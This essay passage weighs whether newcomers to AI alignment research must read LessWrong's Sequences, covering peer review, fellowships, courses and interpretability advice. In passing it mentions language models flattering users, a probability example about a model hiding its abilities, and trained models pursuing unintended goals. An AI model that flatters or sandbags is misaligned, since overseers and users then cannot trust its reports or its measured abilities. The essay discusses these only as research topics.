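Reading more of the Sequences may not help someone find the mistakes, either. *Eliezer Yudkowsky is frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong* criticizes, among other things, Yudkowsky's treatment of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. A commenter who had marked undergraduates' work agreed that he was mistaken, but said the error was subtle and that students often make far worse ones. Someone who had learned about zombies only from the Sequences would have little chance of noticing the error. A critic needs to know philosophy of mind to check that passage,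 and may know it without having spent any time on LessWrong.

Critics sometimes cite the fact that most criticism of LessWrong appears elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that the reading requirement shields the community's views. As one member replied, most people are not members, so even a perfectly open-minded group would get most of its criticism from outside.

### Claims that outsiders can check

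Some claims can be judged without special reading, such as the claim that LessWrong's members were early to take COVID seriously. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum looked into this and called it a myth, noting that shops in several North American cities had sold out of face masks in January 2020, well before the oldest LessWrong post with a "covid-19" tag. This evidence isn't conclusive, since members may have discussed the virus earlier without using the tag, and a run on masks doesn't show that most people were worried. But anyone can look up the dates, and having read the Sequences doesn't help either side.

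A doctoral student researching AI safety at Oxford made a broader proposal on the same forum, to put the community's claims through peer review at respected journals and conferences. The student had read the Sequences, thought they were mostly good and believed there was a real chance that AI would kill everyone, so this critic was hard to dismiss as an outsider who had missed the point.

The student argued that comments and upvotes are no substitute for peer review, because commenters often aren't experts and can't stop a weak argument from being published. Most people never read a dispute that continues several replies deep, so the post appears to them to be unchallenged. If enough readers then call an idea "worth looking into", it may start to sound probable, and researchers may begin to build on it. The student thought this had happened with the claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate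 humans would probably kill everyone, and said nobody had defended that claim in a peer-reviewed paper or academic book.

Some alignment researchers worry that academic reviewers would reject their work because the reviewers lack the background. In reply, the student pointed to a paper that explicitly argued AI could cause human extinction and had passed review at an established AI journal. The student still thought researchers should investigate unreviewed ideas, because otherwise the subject would never have started. But the student thought policymakers and funders should wait until someone turns an idea into a paper that reviewers can assess.

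However, peer review has its own selection problem. Editors often choose reviewers who have published on the same subject, and as AI safety grows, more of those reviewers will come from inside the field. Peer review is an outside check only if some reviewers don't already share the authors' assumptions.

In July 2026, Navaie of Lancaster University made a more systematic criticism in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie (2026) accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe and argues that the field therefore needs stronger evidence than ordinary AI research does. One demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but it is much harder to show that a model will never do something dangerous. Good average results can also hide a rare disaster.

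Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail, and four reported worst-case results or tests designed to make a system fail. Only one met the standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim.

With ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could still be well above zero. When a researcher finds 0 cases among n papers, the top of the 95% range by Navaie's method is

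1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ 13.84 = 27.8%.

The full study will cover at least 30 papers. If none of 30 cited an independent check, the figure would fall to about 11%. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, but two people will code each paper in the full study.

The count may also miss checks made after a paper came out, and a larger sample won't fix that. Other researchers usually try to replicate a result after it is published, so a paper can rarely cite its own replication. The count also doesn't show whether alignment researchers do worse than other AI researchers.

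Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles, with a three-level scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could use. The principles include independent verification and quantifying the remaining risk where possible. Four levels of disclosure would let a company protect dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The code is meant to let reviewers, funders and people affected by a system inspect and challenge the evidence behind a claim, but it would not certify any AI system as safe. Navaie recognizes that the first adopters may be at a disadvantage because they take on extra work that their competitors avoid.

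An outsider checking a claim under this code would need to understand the methods, but not the history of LessWrong's discussions. This would help most with experimental claims, such as the claim that a training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users. It would help less with the orthogonality thesis, because no one can replicate a philosophical argument. A critic has to read the argument, but a clear statement of it takes only a few pages.

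## Can someone enter alignment research today without this reading?

Fellowships, courses and government institutes now bring many newcomers into alignment research, and they publish what they expect of applicants. They mostly ask for code, proofs, finished research or a concern about AI risk. A newcomer can offer all of these without having read the Sequences, though some theoretical work still depends on ideas developed on LessWrong.

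### What fellowships ask for

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley or London. When it advertised its summer 2026 program, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, with about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security. MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that program, the largest so far. MATS accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants. If that rate held for the summer program, roughly 1,700 to 3,000 people applied.

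MATS tells applicants they should already be familiar with "AI risk models", meaning accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. But its *Frequently asked questions* says nobody needs prior experience in AI safety. An applicant without that experience could become familiar with the risk models by reading a few of the main arguments in an afternoon. Mentors want evidence that someone learns quickly and can do research, and MATS counts blog posts and open-source software as evidence along with publications.

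AI companies run similar programs. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each working with its researchers for four months. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that it said would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over credentials.

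Published criteria don't show how mentors choose. According to MATS, the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment" and have credible references. Someone who has spent years on LessWrong probably finds it easier to sound committed than a physicist who became interested last month. The Sequences could therefore help an applicant even though nobody requires them. At most one applicant in 14 gets in, so many will read anything that might improve their chances.

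Relevant reading probably helps more than the Sequences. SPAR, a part-time program that matches beginners with mentors, advises applicants to name the particular papers or topics that guide their interests instead of writing that they follow discussions and read papers.

These programs are also harder to get into than LessWrong. The forum's moderators were rejecting roughly three-quarters or more of new comments in the spring of 2023, but a rejected commenter could try again the next day. MATS rejects at least 93% of applicants, who then have to wait for another round. It also expects 40 hours of work a week for 12 weeks, and allows 20 hours a week only for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. A professor with a lab to run who couldn't spare 40 hours for the Sequences is unlikely to have 480 for a fellowship. Fellowships have opened the field mainly to students and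 people changing careers.

### Courses with fixed hours

A busy person could more easily take BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, which is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, students read and write for two to three hours (12 to 18 in total), then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and an expert. People who don't know how language models work need another two hours of preparation, and BlueDot strongly recommends taking its AI strategy course first.

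Unlike the Sequences, BlueDot Impact's course has a definite end and someone to answer questions. According to the outline that accompanies its first unit, *The technical challenge with AI*, students choose a focus and write a one-page plan in the last unit.

BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and says "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. That is under 10% of those trained, but many students presumably never meant to change careers.

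Some courses ask for even less. *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an eight-week reading group run by the student group MIT AI Alignment, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings. MATS used to have its fellows take a course called Alignment 201, but replaced it with discussions of AI strategy in the winter of 2023–24. MATS found that 38% of that cohort considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program.

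ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) trains people to write code for experiments. It planned to take about 30 people for four to five weeks in London in October 2026. Applicants had to pass a coding test and an interview, and those admitted received about eight hours of reading and exercises on programming tools and linear algebra. Participants mostly program in pairs, with a few short readings alongside the exercises. In the last week they reproduce a research paper or do a small project.

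TARA teaches the same material part-time in cities across Asia and the Pacific. Of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025, nine (60%) had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%, and graduates with good news may have been easier to track. There was no comparison group, and some of the nine might have found a position anyway.

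### Jobs and doctorates

Employers ask for more than courses do, but they mostly want finished work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, advertised for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its red team, the group that attacks safety measures to find their weaknesses. Candidates needed at least a year of professional programming and at least one substantial, completed research project in AI safety, security or alignment that included experiments on leading language models.

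Someone who has read every alignment essay on LessWrong but never run an experiment would not meet that requirement. Neither would an excellent machine-learning researcher who has worked only on making models faster. The researcher would first need a safety project, and a fellowship is one way to get one.

Another of the institute's advertisements, for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* working on model transparency, comes closer to what the Sequences are meant to teach. It lists the ability to read research critically, identify flawed arguments and "poke holes in safety claims". A candidate might well have learned some of that from Yudkowsky, but could equally have learned it by refereeing papers or studying statistics.

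Doctoral programs are the oldest way into alignment research. University departments generally choose students by their grades, references and research experience, and a supervisor then recommends reading for the student's research problem. MATS suggests a master's degree or doctorate in AI safety with a strong supervisor as one way to prepare an application.

A doctorate isn't essential either. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, has only an undergraduate degree. He joked in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the most important thing he had done was not waste five years on a PhD. His is only one case, so it doesn't show how often people succeed in the field without a doctorate.

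### When to stop reading

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who has supervised around 60 MATS fellows, advises newcomers to spend at most a month learning the basics of the field, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by projects of one or two weeks, continuing only the best. Someone who followed this plan would have run several small experiments within two months. By contrast, most of the early LessWrong contributors whom the site's developers interviewed in 2017 had spent months reading before they posted anything.

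Nanda's essentials, none of which come from the Sequences, are linear algebra, enough programming to build a small language model, and four techniques for studying a model's insides. In one of them, activation patching, a researcher copies some of a model's internal values from one run into another to see whether its answer changes. In another, linear probing, a researcher tries to read a fact from those values with a simple formula.

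One of his exercises shows what a beginner can do early on. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small model, and records the small model's internal values for each. The "happiness" direction is the difference between the two averages:

v = average(values for happy prompts) − average(values for sad prompts).

The newcomer then adds v to the small model's internal values while it writes, and asks another model to rate how happy the text is. If the ratings don't rise, the newcomer learns the same day that something is wrong with the code or the idea.

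Nanda says people, especially academic types, often make the mistake of spending months reading papers before writing any code. He recommends putting minimal effort into most papers and a lot into a few, and reading at least one carefully from beginning to end. He tells newcomers not to read even his own list of favorite papers in full.

In the comments, a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda suggested trying a small project over a weekend and warned against obsessing over the optimal thing to do. The graduate recognized the problem and described a habit of following links from one piece of advice to the next, and getting much less done as a result. The Sequences link constantly to other essays, so reading them could make this habit worse.

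This advice suits interpretability better than some other areas. Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, because it needs little computing power and experiments give quick results. A newcomer studying whether humans could justifiably trust a superintelligent machine has no such quick experiments to run, and may need to read much more to find out which ideas have already failed.

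Nanda posted the guide on LessWrong, so a newcomer can use the forum to find practical advice without reading the founder's essays.

### Shorter versions of the old path

LessWrong members have also tried to shorten the reading, most famously with the Highlights. Few respondents in the forum's recent surveys chose the answer saying they had read the Highlights, but that count leaves out some readers. Anyone who went on to read more of the Sequences would have chosen a different answer, and people who read the Highlights and then left the forum wouldn't have taken the survey.

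Akash, a member who read the whole selection (49 essays at the time), shortened it further to a few sentences per essay. The notes take minutes to read and give a fair idea of what the essays are about. Akash warned that they were not meant to replace the originals, and admitted that the note on the thermodynamics essay didn't capture it well.

One of the notes shows what can go wrong. Summarizing an essay on what counts as evidence, Akash wrote that a piece of evidence should not be able to explain both a claim and its opposite. Taken literally, that is too strict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model is hiding some of its abilities, and that a test gives an odd result 60% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. After an odd result, the odds are

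(30 ÷ 70) × (60 ÷ 20) = 9 ÷ 7,

which is a probability of about 56%. The odd result could have happened either way, but it was still good evidence because it was three times as likely if the model was hiding something. Akash states the correct rule in a later note, on Bayes's theorem, so this was presumably a slip of compression. A reader who saw only the first note would learn a bad rule.

Short versions are easier to correct, though. Yudkowsky now considers his original introduction to Bayes's theorem obsolete, as Akash mentions, and sends readers to a newer guide. The guide comes from Arbital, a site of concept pages that he helped create and LessWrong has since absorbed. A concept page can explain one idea without assuming that the reader has read a previous essay.

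Question-and-answer sites shorten the reading further. On AISafety.info, which the video maker Rob Miles started, volunteers write short answers to common questions, including why people couldn't simply switch off a dangerous AI.

Others have rewritten the forum's arguments for machine-learning researchers. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a series on the Alignment Forum and as a paper on arXiv. They asked what happens if training produces a model that pursues its own goal, one that matched the intended goal only during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, appeared at ICLR in 2024. It presents much of the general case for worrying about misaligned AI in terms machine-learning researchers would already know.

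Posting on arXiv gives an argument a form that academics recognize and can easily cite. Judging by Hobbhahn's conversations, the format alone probably gains some readers, but it is hard to say how many, because authors are likely to pick their best forum posts for the extra work. Posting this kind of writing became more difficult in October 2025, when arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. A restated forum argument could easily count as a position paper.

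### AI models as reading aids

A newcomer can now ask an AI model to explain much of the material. When Gasarch got stuck on an unfamiliar term, he had to search or guess. A current model can usually explain one in seconds and give the standard academic name for the idea. It can also search for the forum's earlier discussions of an argument, which are hard for outsiders to find. The newcomer still has to open the old thread and check that it covers the point.

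Nanda thinks newcomers who don't use language models regularly are missing out, because the models often beat novices, though they struggle to beat experts. He uses them to search the literature, summarize papers and answer questions while he reads. He also suggests that newcomers give a model a survey of the field, explain a technique in their own words and ask what they got wrong.

Models tend to flatter people, so he recommends pretending that someone else wrote the explanation and asking for brutal criticism. To check facts, he suggests asking several models the same question, or asking for quotations and verifying that they are real. He admits that he often doesn't bother, because the best models had become pretty good by September 2025.

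Some people do learn with a language model's help. One commenter on Nanda's guide, a former MATS fellow of his, compared three models (all since replaced by newer ones) for reading papers and preferred Google's Gemini for its simple, wordy explanations. ARENA's introductory week covers using language models to speed up learning. None of this shows how many newcomers read with a model's help, or whether they understand more than those who read alone.

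LessWrong's moderators restrict AI-written text because writers should be able to explain their own claims, but that reason doesn't rule out using a model to help with reading. Explaining an idea to a model, being corrected and trying again should make someone better at explaining it. Someone who pastes in the model's own explanation may not be able to defend any of it. MATS makes a similar distinction. It forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a test explicitly allows it, even though Nanda, one of its mentors, urges newcomers to learn with one.

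### Can people absorb the ideas without the text?

In one LessWrong discussion, members argued about whether anyone still needs to read the original essays, after a remark that they are probably not required reading because many current members pick up the norms without them. One member replied that anyone who thinks the Sequences are about norms "definitely" needs to read them, because Yudkowsky explicitly denies that they are. People can create or abolish norms, but which ways of thinking lead to accurate beliefs depends on how the world is.

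Another member defended the remark, arguing that most people who benefit from one of Yudkowsky's essays have probably never read it, just as most people who benefit from the saying "the map is not the territory" have never read Alfred Korzybski, who wrote it in 1931. They learned the idea secondhand or thirdhand. A newcomer whom other members keep asking for concrete predictions is learning the lesson of "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", whether or not anyone mentions the essay.

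The critic's best reply was that people can pass on a habit by example, but not an interpretation of quantum mechanics, which takes reading and mathematics. For example, suppose each step of an argument has a 90% chance of being repeated correctly in each retelling. After three retellings, a one-step piece of advice has a 73% chance (0.9³) of being intact, while a five-step argument has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵), although people may still be repeating its conclusion.

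The defender of absorbing norms then said that LessWrong is for learning about each other's models, not for having an argument. The critic asked in astonishment where the defender had learned that. The defender explained that they had meant shouting matches, and conceded that others might not share their view of the site. Someone who picked up the original statement from a local group would have learned a rule that many members reject. But the defender said they had read the Sequences, so reading them evidently doesn't prevent such misunderstandings either.

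Akash's experience is closer to a test. Before reading the Highlights, Akash had spent several months in Berkeley among people who often mentioned biases, Bayes's rule and slogans from the essays. Akash still found plenty of new material in the reading, and it made some familiar ideas clearer. For example, Akash already knew that disagreeing with a group is hard, but learned from one essay that being the first to disagree feels more like wearing a clown suit to school than wearing black.

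This is one enthusiastic reader's account, but it suggests that someone can pick up the habits from other people and still get more from the text. The habits are probably enough for a newcomer who wants to run experiments, since a failed experiment corrects a misunderstanding faster than an essay does. A newcomer who wants to criticize one of Yudkowsky's arguments needs to read the original, because secondhand versions may leave out a crucial step.

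### Where the forum still controls entry

Forum knowledge matters most in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and trust others. *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (2023) describes the people building this field as coming from the AI alignment community. MATS has a fellowship stream in agent foundations under the researcher Abram Demski. According to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, applicants must be able to read and write proofs, and must know some probability theory and expected utility theory. Universities teach all of these. Demski also prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009.

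Updateless decision theory recommends choosing the policy that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation. Suppose a stranger who can predict your behavior flips a coin. On tails, the stranger asks you for $100. On heads, the stranger gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now simply loses $100, but before the flip, a policy of paying was worth

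0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so the theory says to pay. A mathematician could learn this in an afternoon, but would probably have to go to LessWrong or to papers by its members to find out what people have tried since.

Even here, Demski requires skill with proofs but only prefers familiarity with the forum's theory. Across its theory track, MATS considers an applicant's background less important than a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work. One mentor in the track, who wants to understand how groups of intelligent agents behave, requires no qualifications and looks for very clear and curious thinking.

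Another stream applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. According to MATS, its mentors don't expect applicants to know the theory and ask them to do some background reading only if they pass the first round. This greatly reduces the total time applicants spend reading. If 1,000 people apply and 100 pass, a 20-hour reading list takes 20,000 hours in total when everyone has to read it beforehand, and 2,000 when only those 100 do. LessWrong can't copy this exactly because a forum has no first round, but its moderators could let a newcomer post a short objection and recommend reading only if the discussion is productive.

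The forum also still affects people's reputations. MATS recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as "great platforms for sharing ideas and getting feedback", and wants its theory fellows to write for the agent foundations and alignment theory communities as well as for companies and academic venues. Someone with a good experiment can rely on its results at a conference or in an application, but someone with a promising, unproved idea about superintelligent machines and no published work or contacts has fewer places to present it. The people most likely to take that idea seriously are on the forum, and they may well reply by linking to an essay for the newcomer to read.
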